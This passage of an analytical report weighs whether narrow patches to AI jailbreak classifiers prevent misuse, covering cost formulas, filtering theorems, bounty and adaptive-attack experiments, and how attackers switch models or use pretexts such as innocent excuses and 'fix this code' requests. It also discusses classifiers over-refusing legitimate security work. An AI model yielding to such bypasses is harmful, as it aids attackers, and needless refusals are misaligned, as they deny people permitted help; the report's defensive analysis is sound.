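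If skilled attackers also do more damage, using averages in the formula can overstate the harm a patch prevents. Suppose 66 of the 99 blocked attackers in the example are novices who would each do $2,000 of harm, and 33 are experts who would each do $50,000. Suppose also that 70% of the novices and all of the experts find another way. The average d is still 0.8 and the average H is $18,000, so the formula gives about $356,000 of harm prevented. But the patch stopped only novices, so it actually prevented about $40,000 of harm, less than the $50,000 cost to users. A developer should therefore estimate d and H separately for each kind of attacker.

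### The case for raising the attacker's costs

Even so, defenders of patching can argue that blocking the easiest methods is worthwhile. An attacker starts with the easiest method. If a patch blocks it, the next one takes more money, time or skill, and some attackers will decide the attack is no longer worth it. Novices are the most likely to give up, because they depend most on methods that other people have published. Anthropic says its classifiers make successful jailbreaks of Fable 5 "very costly and high-effort to produce".

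A patch can also delay harm. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made a model's safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level because the simulated novices needed a long time to carry out a harmful project, so a developer that responded within a month would be quick enough. The researchers warn that this argument is hard to make where a few requests can do significant harm, which is true of some software attacks. Even then, a delay can help if the owners of vulnerable programs use it to repair them.

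A patch also gives the developer more chances to notice attackers who have to search for a new jailbreak. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of alerting the developer's monitoring staff. An attacker who succeeds on the first try would probably go unnoticed, but one who needs 50 attempts has about a 64% chance of triggering at least one alert, if the chances are independent. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting for repeated signals before responding, since acting on every alert is expensive when few users are attackers and ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. Waiting would protect a programmer who triggers one alert by accident, but it offers less protection to a penetration tester, whose ordinary work could trigger alerts every day.

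*The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2005) presents an economic model of a firm that uses a detector against hackers who respond to it. The detector is valuable only if the share of intrusions it catches exceeds a threshold that depends on what the hackers stand to gain and lose, and its value comes mainly from deterring them. By analogy, an attacker should care about the chance of being stopped across all the available routes, which a 99% block rate on one of them may hardly change.

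How many attackers a patch deters depends on how much more the next route costs. If the closed route cost an attacker $50 and the next costs $5,000, the patch deters everyone who expected to gain between $50 and $5,000. If the next costs $60, it deters almost nobody.

Timm and colleagues estimated that an attacker who used their toolkit and chose techniques at random would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold, and the researchers warn that people stopped by one model could "shop around" for another.

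This is good evidence that cheap routes existed in July 2026, but not that they were as useful. The estimates cover universal jailbreaks in any of five fields, from biological weapons to hacking, and someone who jailbreaks a less capable model may still not get the help they wanted. An attacker would also have to build a toolkit first. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, so Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could be easier to break than the results suggest. Still, for tasks that the cheaper models can do, a patch to Fable 5 raises an attacker's costs by a few hundred dollars at most, plus the trouble of switching. That might deter a curious teenager, but hardly anyone who expects to make money from the attack.

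The same reasoning favours patching when the model is far ahead of its rivals at a task. The attacker then has to find another jailbreak for that model, which may take a lot of work, and the developer can watch the attempts.

### What theory proves about filters

Theoretical work on filtering gives some reason to doubt that filters alone could ever block every jailbreak, though people often take it to prove more than it does. The work is relevant to a developer who might hope to keep patching until no easy jailbreak is left.

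*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) considers a filter that reads each prompt before a more powerful model does. The paper assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, has no access to the model's internal workings and must let innocent prompts through with high probability. It also assumes, as is common in cryptography, that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can set quickly but nobody can solve without a minimum amount of computing time.

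From this they prove that there are models that no such filter can protect. If the source of innocent prompts is varied enough, one can construct a model with harmful prompts that the filter cannot tell apart from the innocent ones. The proof relies on the model having more computing power than the filter, which lets it do calculations that the filter cannot.

A second theorem covers filters that read the model's answers, and it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. To prove it, the researchers construct both the model and the measure of harm. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the proof and makes clear that the new measure counts answers as harmful even when the original prompts were innocent. The theorem therefore concerns harm that can be hard to recognise in principle, and is less relevant to a filter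 looking for working exploit code.

Both theorems prove that certain models exist, not that every commercial model is one of them. An earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), acknowledges that the model in its main proof "may exhibit contrived behavior". It adds that weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show how many attackers can bypass a particular filter.

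The Quanta Magazine headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) thus overstates the theorems. Even if every filter has a hole, d depends on how many attackers can find it and how much effort it takes them, and the theorems quantify neither. They do undermine any promise that a small, fast filter will stop all jailbreaks on any model, which is roughly what US officials reportedly demanded of Anthropic in June.

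The researchers conclude that reliable filtering needs access to the model's internals and about as much computing power as the model itself. That would remove much of the appeal of a narrow patch, which is that it takes few resources.

An experiment by Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, seems to support the same conclusion. They gave several kinds of filter increasingly large computing budgets, and the rate of harmful output fell but levelled off above zero on every model. However, they identified harmful output largely by keywords, and some of the remaining output may have been harmless text containing those keywords, so the experiment is weak evidence for a permanent minimum.

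### Which terms anyone can measure

A developer can get r from its tests before release, and it knows how many requests it receives. It can estimate the average Δf by running the old and new classifiers on the same traffic and having people check the requests that only the new one blocks. Estimating N_g and Δf_g is harder, because the developer often doesn't know which users work in security. It usually has to guess c_g, the harm from a false block, because logs don't record what the user would have done with the answer.

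A is hard to measure because attacks are rare. At the rate in the worked example, a random sample of 10,000 sessions would contain one attack on average, and about 37% of such samples would contain none. The same sample would contain about 50 of the added false positives. Developers can search for known techniques instead, but they will miss the attackers they do not recognise. Axelsson had the same difficulty with intrusions and described his base rates as subjective.

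Nobody can observe d directly once an attacker switches to another company's model or a private computer. A developer might see the same account try another prompt, but if the account becomes inactive, the attacker may have given up or gone elsewhere. Estimates of H rely mainly on expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues have experts estimate the number of attempts and the damage, and call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes that attackers already have access to the AI abilities in question and leaves modelling safeguards for later. Calculating how much harm a patch prevents therefore requires separate figures for r and d as well as the paper's estimates of harm.

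The estimated benefit of a patch depends far more on the guesses than on the measurement that developers tend to publish. Raising r from 95% to 99% increases the estimate by about 4%. Lowering d from 0.98 to 0.8 increases it tenfold, and both values of d would be reasonable guesses for many techniques.

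## Experiments on patched classifiers and attackers who adapt

Laboratory experiments measure r, the share of attempts that a patch blocks, fairly well. They can also measure part of d, the share of blocked attackers who succeed some other way, because researchers can observe attackers who change their prompts, though not those who switch to another model. The results depend heavily on whether attackers are allowed to adapt to the defence, because filters that stop nearly every known attack often do much worse against someone who has studied them.

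### Learning from one reported example

In 2024, Peng and colleagues tested a defense that closely resembles a narrow patch. The models they used are long out of date, but the experiment reproduces the situation of a developer who has just received a report of a jailbreak. The researchers placed the same classifier, which read only incoming requests, in front of three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They attacked these systems with six known jailbreak techniques and patched the classifier after seeing between 1 and 25 successful attacks of each kind.

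The researchers then tested the patches on harmful requests that were not in the training data. One set of attacks used the same six techniques, and another used altered versions to simulate attackers who adjust a method after a patch. Retraining the classifier on a single example of each technique, plus imitations of that example, cut the success rate by an average of 99.6% for the same techniques and 93.6% for the altered versions. Of every 1,000 attacks that would have worked before the patch, about 4 still worked if they used the original technique, and about 64 if they used an altered version. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its July patch is also for the technique as reported.

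Much of the protection came from the imitations. Without them, about 12% of attacks in the two sets combined still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when the researchers generated 1,000 imitations per technique. They also tried a simpler patch, using text patterns that a language model wrote to match the reported prompts. This patch cut the success rate of the same techniques more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its effect on altered versions than the retrained classifier did. A developer who tested only the reported technique would miss that weakness.

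All the patches increased refusals of harmless WildChat requests, and the retrained classifier increased them least. The researchers caution that the test itself partly explains this result. The original classifier had probably never trained on WildChat, so retraining also taught it what WildChat conversations look like. Two tools for removing inappropriate content had also screened the conversations and probably removed some of the harmless requests most likely to trigger a filter.

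The researchers also chose the alterations behind the 93.6% figure in advance, so the attackers never saw the patched classifier. The figure therefore estimates protection against the next obvious variation rather than against someone who keeps trying until something works. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how a developer makes patches may design attacks to avoid them. They also warn against relying on patches alone where one harmful answer can do substantial damage, since the damage may occur before the developer makes a patch.

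Anthropic adopted the method anyway in the safeguards for its more capable models, according to *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026). The paper also found that when a pipeline learns from reported attacks, an attacker can manipulate it into blocking harmless requests.

### Training on a description of forbidden content

A developer can also train a classifier to block forbidden content, whatever jailbreak technique the attacker uses. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of school chemistry. A language model then wrote examples for each category. To vary the examples, the researchers translated them, paraphrased them and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks.

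A classifier trained from a constitution learns to recognise the subject of a request rather than the way of asking that a narrow patch targets, so it may catch a disguised request of a kind nobody has reported. In practice the two methods overlap, because Sharma and colleagues also trained on successful attacks from an automated system. These attacks and the matching harmless questions generally made up less than 2% of the training examples.

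They turned to this method after early experiments in which they trained a model to stop misbehaving on attacks that had succeeded. The improvement did not reliably carry over to other settings, such as from ordinary text to code. This seems to conflict with the results of Peng and colleagues, who found good protection against altered techniques. But Peng and colleagues retrained a separate classifier on many imitations and tested alterations that were fairly close to the original. A patch may therefore work well against techniques very similar to the reported one but poorly against less similar ones.

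Adding examples from the list of permitted content improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless requests can use a stricter threshold without exceeding the limits on false positives. In preliminary tests, the researchers also reduced false positives by adding harmless categories that an earlier version had blocked too often. A developer could do the same when patching, for instance by adding the repair of one's own code, but this would help only where the repair can be distinguished from an attack by the text alone.

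### How the broad classifiers held up

Sharma and colleagues tested their prototype by offering people up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of the 405 people they invited took an active part and spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. However, the prototype refused nearly half of ordinary traffic, so we can infer little from this result about a filter that people could use.

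The researchers tested a more usable version, aimed at chemical weapons, with automated attacks that included techniques absent from its training. The classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. People had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but they had not yet specifically attacked this version, the one with the low refusal rate.

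In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system built with the new method for a week. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A filter can therefore block 95% of a large set of attacks and still be defeated by a universal jailbreak within a week.

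Anthropic noted that the demo was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. This is a good point about chemical weapons but a weaker one about software, because an attacker can run exploit code to see whether it works.

The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have patched them. A patch on the sixth day might well have blocked the winning jailbreak. The value of such a patch depends on how long the participants would then have needed to find another jailbreak, which the demo can't show.

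### The second generation

In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues again paid people to attack the older design, along with three newer ones, this time with eight questions. The table counts a bypass as serious if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost of safeguards (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
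|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads each answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, with a cheap classifier passing suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme, but outside experts found some | 27.8 | 0.036% |
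| Final system, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | None | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and Anthropic estimates that it uses roughly 1% as much computation as the model it guards. The saving in computation is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because serious bypasses are so rare. At the two-stage design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious bypasses on average, and one or none about half the time by chance. There is better evidence that the newer designs as a group are more robust than the older one, because they had 8 serious bypasses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older design's rate. However, the tests differed in the models being guarded and in some of the questions and payments.

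The two-stage design shows that whether testers find a universal jailbreak depends on who they are and how long they search. No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that produced fully detailed answers to all the questions, but experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Some bypasses are also less useful to attackers than the counts suggest. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaking methods on Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with the other. An attacker who gets past a filter may therefore have a much weaker assistant, which would lower H, the harm per success. The researchers expect that attackers can find methods that weaken the model less.

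The final system refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% the older design refused when Cunningham and colleagues tested it again. Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop because it compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. Much of the additional drop probably came from differences in thresholds, rules or traffic.

Scientists may also face a higher refusal rate, even though the overall rate is lower. The component that reads the model's internal activity flagged more harmless scientific requests than the ordinary classifiers, even though the researchers had set them all to refuse the same share of general chat. In the final system, that component screens all traffic and contributes slightly more than half of the final score for suspicious exchanges. The comparison of the four designs gives refusal rates only for all traffic combined.

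All of these systems guard against weapons of mass destruction, where few legitimate users need the forbidden details. The experiments show that training on a description can give broad protection with few refusals when the forbidden subject is fairly distinct, but they don't establish that it would work as well for dual-use security requests.

### Why a fixed test set overstates protection

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed collection of known attacks. Nobody designed those attacks to beat that defence, and developers may have used similar ones in training. The score is also an average, and attackers do not pick prompts at random. If a filter stops 99 of 100 known prompts, it scores 99%, but an attacker who finds the remaining prompt can use it every time.

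*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a defence could work if it had to cover only one forbidden topic, bomb-making. The researchers' classifier stopped all but one of 321 published jailbreaks, and that one got past it consistently.

In this old experiment, the researchers tested 16 defences: ten models with various kinds of safety training and six classifiers. The attackers could read the defences' instructions and query each part of the system separately, which is more access than an outsider normally has. At least one type of attack beat every defence. The published jailbreaks failed completely against most of the models, so a test with those jailbreaks alone would have made those models look safe.

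The researchers had given three of the models something close to a patch by training them to refuse, using 3,725 recorded attacks. Afterwards, the models resisted both the published jailbreaks and an automated method that produced similar ones. But a different approach, which the researchers had found by hand and the training did not cover, still worked in 10% to 60% of tries, depending on the model. With only ten tries per model, the exact rates are unreliable.

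Wang and colleagues also measured how many harmless requests a classifier would have to refuse in order to stop every successful attack they had found. To stop one of their attacks, each of the five existing classifiers would have had to refuse at least 30% of a set of ordinary instructions, and one would have had to refuse all of them. A developer who only lowered the threshold to stop that attack would have made the product much less useful. Retraining might have blocked fewer harmless requests, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it.

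### Attacks designed around a defence

An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to get past a particular defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) shows how much difference this can make. JBShield looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity instead of in the text. Its developers had reported that in some settings no attacks succeeded, including attacks they had adapted to JBShield themselves.

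Derya and Sunar tested JBShield on Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model. Their attacker knew everything about the model and the defence, and could run up to 600 rounds of automated improvement for each harmful request. An attack aimed only at the model's own refusals got past JBShield between 1% and 6% of the time. When they adapted the attack to JBShield as well, it succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five set-ups, and 53.4% in the most successful one. These rates leave out requests for which the method produced no candidate attack. With those included, the most successful set-up worked on about 47 of 100 requests.

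The researchers also recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples, from 10 to 50, and the attack kept working. They concluded that the weakness was in JBShield's design. If so, a developer would have gained little by recalibrating the detector on more examples.

They then built a replacement that checks the model's internal activity at more points. Their best attack against it, again with full knowledge of the defence, succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing. A developer would want this from a patch, because the next attack then requires more computing and not just a different method. But the same people designed both the defence and the attacks on it, as with JBShield's original 0%, so the 7% doesn't deserve much confidence until someone else has tried to break the defence.

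*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass existing defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The title refers to the advantage that attackers have in all such contests, because a developer has to release a defence before attackers decide how to get around it.

A defence that an adaptive attack has beaten in the laboratory may still be useful, because someone attacking a commercial model usually can't see its internal activity or the classifier's scores. Tests that give the attacker full knowledge of a defence indicate what it can withstand in the worst case. To find out how many real attackers a patch stops, a developer also needs tests that give the attacker only ordinary access.

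### Automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

The most relevant test with ordinary access is Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco first published it in June 2026, so its tests of Fable 5 appear to predate the July patch. An open-weight model without safeguards wrote the attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, working from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. This attacking model received only the text of the replies. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five other AI models judged the answer harmful.

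In about 47,000 attempts on each model, fixed disguises succeeded 0.17% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. Attacks that used the model's replies to choose the next prompt succeeded for 8.5% of the requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. These rates are about 50 times the fixed-disguise rate for Opus 4.8 and more than 100 times the rate for Fable 5. Most of the successful adaptive attacks needed only one or two rounds of changes.

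Some of Fable 5's advantage came from not answering. It replied to only 56% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only the prompts that got a reply, the adaptive search succeeded about equally often against both models (9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8). Not answering does protect against misuse, but the study used only harmful requests, so it cannot show how many harmless ones Fable 5 would also have left unanswered.

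In cybersecurity, the two models differed much more. Franco pooled results from the adaptive search and a simpler method that reworded each request once, and found success rates of 9.2% for Opus 4.8 and 0.3% for Fable 5. For requests to develop exploits, the rates were 21.9% and zero. This matters for the July patch because Fable 5 sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so an attacker whom the patch stops may reach a less capable model that is easier to jailbreak. Franco did not model Anthropic's production filters, which would lower the rates in practice.

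Fable 5 scored nearly perfectly in this category, even though Amazon's researchers had got useful output from it by asking it to fix code. A benchmark like Franco's can miss this technique because it starts with openly harmful requests, such as one to exploit a flaw and gain control of a system. A request to fix code would not be among them, and the judges might well have rated the answer harmless. A model could therefore score well before a patch and no better after it, even if the patch completely blocked the reported technique.

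Franco later added Fable 5.1, and the two methods used on all three models succeeded against it 8.2% of the time, compared with 2.7% for Fable 5. This comparison does not test the July patch, because Fable 5.1 is a different model and Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on it. The increase was also uneven. In cybersecurity, the rate rose only from 0.3% to 1.2%, while the adaptive search became less successful on requests that endanger children.

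### How closely the experiments resemble real use

Laboratory attackers have several advantages over real ones. Some can inspect the defence, and many get quick feedback. Sharma and colleagues, for example, told participants which answers had met the standard and let them try again. In most experiments, the defence stays the same and nobody closes the accounts of people who trigger it repeatedly. A real attacker who needs thousands of attempts may not get that many.

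In other ways the experiments don't test the defence hard enough. Participants in Sharma and colleagues' programme were paid once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for anything better. Franco's adaptive search stopped after three rounds. A criminal group or a state could spend far longer on one valuable target. The outside experts who broke the two-stage design show that a few skilled people can succeed where a large bounty programme fails.

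The rates therefore don't translate directly into values of r and d for a real patch. The broad pattern is more reliable because it appears in experiments with very different attackers. Protection is best against attacks that resemble the training examples, weaker against altered versions, and weakest against attackers who can keep adapting to the defence. A narrow patch trained on one technique should follow the same pattern.

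There is much less evidence on harmless requests. Peng and colleagues counted refusals on general chat, Cunningham and colleagues on general chat and all real traffic, and Wang and colleagues on ordinary instructions. Sharma and colleagues tested chemistry questions separately. None of these experiments measured false positives on security professionals' work, such as reviewing unfamiliar code for flaws or writing a test that triggers a flaw. They therefore give no estimate of Δf_g, the rise in the false-positive rate, for the group that a cybersecurity patch is most likely to affect.

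None of them tested attacks on a commercial classifier before and after a specific patch either. CAISI's tests of Fable 5's old and new safeguards come closest, but only Anthropic's summary is public. A better test would randomly assign equally skilled attackers to the old or new classifier, give them the same time, and let them use any technique. It would also run both classifiers on a sample of real security work. If attackers needed 60 minutes to get a working exploit from the old version and 65 from the new one, the patch would have achieved very little, even if it blocked the reported technique every time.

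## What is known about where attackers go after a patch

Real attackers have options that laboratory tests leave out. Someone whose jailbreak stops working can try a variant of it on the same model, switch to another model, or go back to tools without AI. Different people would have the evidence for each of these moves.

If an attacker switched to a variant of the patched technique, the developer's logs would show an account failing with the original and then the same account, or perhaps another with the same payment details, succeeding with a similar request. To test whether the patch caused the change, the developer could release it to a random half of accounts first and compare the two groups.

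A move to another company's model is harder to see, because somebody would have to match an account that went quiet in one company's logs with an account that started up in another's. Nobody keeps central logs for an open-weight model running on a private computer, though investigators might find the model on a seized machine. To detect a return to ordinary hacking tools, investigators would need records of which tools intruders used before and after the patch. Such records are hard to compile because finished attack code often gives no sign of whether a model helped write it.

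### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied how jailbreaks changed between February and December 2023. The models of that time are long out of date, but the study covers months of change rather than a single round of testing. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from WildChat, each with a date. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from places such as Reddit and Discord.

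The other 3,000 jailbreaks are partly simulated. They come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. The researchers extracted 76 distinct jailbreaks and their votes over time from archived copies of the site. They then drew ten for each day, assuming that novices choose the jailbreaks with the most votes and experienced users choose those gaining votes fastest, and paired each draw with a different harmful question.

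The popular jailbreaks changed gradually over the ten months. A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Over the whole period it missed 4.2%, while a detector retrained every week missed 0.3%. The retrained detector's miss rate was also 0.3% in the last month. Both detectors were set to block 0.1% of harmless requests.

The retrained detector needed no human-labeled requests after the first month. Each week it labeled the new requests, and the researchers then trained it on its own labels. This worked as well as having people label every request, because new jailbreaks resembled old ones closely enough for the detector to label nearly all of them correctly.

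However, the method needs enough human-labelled data to start with. When people had labelled only the first week of data, the self-trained detector could not get its false-positive rate down to 0.1%. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% for a detector retrained on human labels. With monthly instead of weekly retraining, it did hardly better than a detector that was never retrained.

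The retrained detector also did badly on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers tested it on jailbreaks generated by two automated methods that were absent from the data, and it caught only 10% and 14% of the successful ones. They had built a second system for such attacks, which checks what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. When the model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the question and tests whether the jailbreak also gets the model to answer ten other harmful questions. It caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. On the main data it was less accurate than the retrained detector, and it acts only after the model has answered, so the researchers suggest using it to alert analysts to new techniques.

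### One patch or continual updating

These results favour repeated updating over a single patch. In the earlier example of a million sessions with 100 attacks, either detector would block about 1,000 harmless sessions, but the fixed one would stop about 96 attacks and the retrained one nearly all 100. Retraining would not make users more likely to be wrongly blocked, on average, because the researchers held the false-positive rate constant. A developer that kept adding patches without resetting the threshold could block more harmless requests with each one.

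The fixed detector still caught more than nine in ten jailbreaks after nine months, which suggests that many people keep using old techniques or close variants of them. But it was trained on a month of varied jailbreaks. A narrow patch that trains a classifier on one new technique gives it less to generalise from, so the patch's protection against later techniques would probably fade faster.

The 99.7% is also an optimistic estimate of what a developer could expect against real attackers. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it, but attackers who adapted did the most damage to defences in the laboratory. The 3,000 examples came from 76 jailbreaks, so each jailbreak appeared about 40 times on average, and the retrained detector often had only to recognise a prompt it had already seen with a different question attached. The study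 covers only universal jailbreaks that work in a single message, which leaves out requests like Amazon's "fix this code".

The study's evidence of displacement is that a population of users changed its preferred techniques. It doesn't track individual users. Piet and colleagues think jailbreaks evolved because developers made their models resistant to the existing ones, which is plausible. But a jailbreak could also lose popularity because people found a more convenient one, and we can't tell from the votes which happened.

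### What individual attackers did

Companies that run models can watch what an attacker does after a refusal, and Google described two such cases in 2025. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, published in January, describes a government-backed group that pasted public jailbreak prompts into Google's model Gemini. When Gemini refused to write a program for overwhelming websites with traffic, the group abandoned the session. Google's *AI Threat Tracker*, published in November, describes a group linked to China that asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the group had already broken into. When Gemini refused, the group gave an innocent-sounding reason for the request and got useful help. It then kept using the same excuse for other tasks.

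The second case directly shows an attacker moving to a variant. In the first, the group seems to have given up, but Google could see only what it did on Gemini, and it may have got the program elsewhere. Both cases followed an ordinary refusal, not a patch to a technique that had been working for the attackers. Someone who has built a tool around a jailbreak has more reason to look for a replacement than someone whose first attempt fails.

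By the summer of 2026, a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim had built a commercial attack platform out of jailbroken Claude models, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*. Three days after that article, Antipov (2026) reported in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* that other cybercriminals had begun to test and distribute the bypass.

A patch could do more good against a shared technique like this one than against a jailbreak only a researcher knows. It would block more attempts, and customers who had only bought access to a tool might be unable to repair it. But the seller would have a financial reason to find another bypass, and could then restore the service for every customer at once. A good measure of what a patch achieved would be how long Trim's customers went without a working tool afterward. The two reports document real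 misuse, but they don't compare customers' access before and after a patch.

OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, described groups that used ChatGPT alongside other companies' models. Such a group could switch easily if one model refused, but using two models at once doesn't show that a patch made it switch. OpenAI also found that attackers were mostly adding AI to their existing methods to work faster. This is the best reason to expect some of them to go back to ordinary tools when a model refuses. This reasoning may apply less to Mythos-class models, which can find flaws that few people could find unaided.

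Bans also make it harder to learn where attackers go. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The company banned the accounts it identified. After a ban, a developer can follow the attackers only if they return and it recognises them, so the most serious cases are often the hardest to follow. The public record also leaves out cases that companies didn't notice or chose not to publish.

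People who jailbreak models in public are easier to follow. Soon after Fable 5's release in June 2026, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed in a post to have bypassed its safeguards, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of those safeguards. Researchers could record when a public jailbreaker posts a working technique, when the developer blocks it and when the same person posts another. This would show how quickly a skilled enthusiast finds a new technique, which may be faster than most criminals do. Researchers would also need to record failed attempts, since people mostly post their successes.

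### The supply of other models

There is much more evidence that attackers have other routes than that they take them. Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that in July 2026, researchers at the technology company Cisco got biological-weapons information out of major chatbots within five turns of conversation. No model resisted completely, and attacks succeeded up to 88% of the time. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models and found that several could do the tasks in Amazon's report, which is also evidence that other routes exist.

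Sometimes an attacker can take the same prompt to a different model. In 2025 CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported two jailbreaks that worked with almost identical wording on services from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (*Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*). SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had patched many jailbreaks in ChatGPT over the years, but that the security firm Kela found previously known jailbreaks worked on Qwen, a newer Chinese model. If the wording transfers, even a novice who can only copy prompts may be able to switch models.

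Attackers may also be able to use older versions of a patched model. In October 2026, the news site Transformer jailbroke Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that, after a long conversation, the model produced an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting. If a developer patches only its newest model, attackers can still use this method on the older ones it offers, although the developer can at least monitor those users.

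Attackers can avoid monitoring altogether by using open-weight models. The New York Times' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) notes that anyone blocked by Claude or ChatGPT can turn to a model with its guardrails removed. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the paper that this had been very complicated a year earlier and that "now you can just do it from your phone."

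These examples show that switching to another model is often easy, but not that the other model is as useful to the attacker. Attackers may also stay with a familiar service, as legitimate customers do, or not know that a better option exists. A test that finds a substitute gives an upper limit on how many attackers a patch could stop for good, but only if the substitute is good enough for the task.

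### How long it takes to find another jailbreak

The harder it is to find a new jailbreak, the more likely an attacker is to give up or go elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that later tested Fable 5, estimated this difficulty in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than 7 hours in another released six months later, roughly a 40-fold increase.

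That is a large improvement, and it would put off many casual users. It is a smaller obstacle for a criminal group, which could pay a specialist for a day's work. The figure also reflects everything that changed between the two models, including new classifiers and training, so it supports investing in safeguards broadly but is weak evidence of the effect of patching one technique. An attacker whose jailbreak has just stopped working may also need less time than an expert starting from nothing, because the attacker can adapt the old technique.

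The institute's times for Fable 5 don't extend this series, because they concern hacking instead of biology.

Counts of working jailbreaks support the same conclusion. 0DIN collects jailbreaks, and its *one jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that it found 130 working bypasses on one Claude release, 91 on the next and 11 on the one after that. 0DIN tested the last model only briefly, so some of the fall reflects a shorter search. An attacker needs only one bypass, so the decline matters only if it makes one harder to find, which the time-to-jailbreak figures measure more directly.

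### An analogy from software security

Software developers have patched flaws for decades, and researchers have counted how often attackers return with a similar attack. These records are better than those on AI jailbreaks, but they offer an analogy rather than evidence about AI models.

Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown software flaws, tracks flaws that attackers exploit before the developer has released a fix. In *Déjà vu-lnerability* (2021), its researcher Maddie Stone counted 24 of them for 2020, including six that were closely related to publicly known flaws. Stone counted 18 between January and mid-June 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that developers had already patched, and four of those were variants of flaws that attackers had exploited in 2021. In many cases, the developer had blocked the known attack's route without repairing the underlying mistake.

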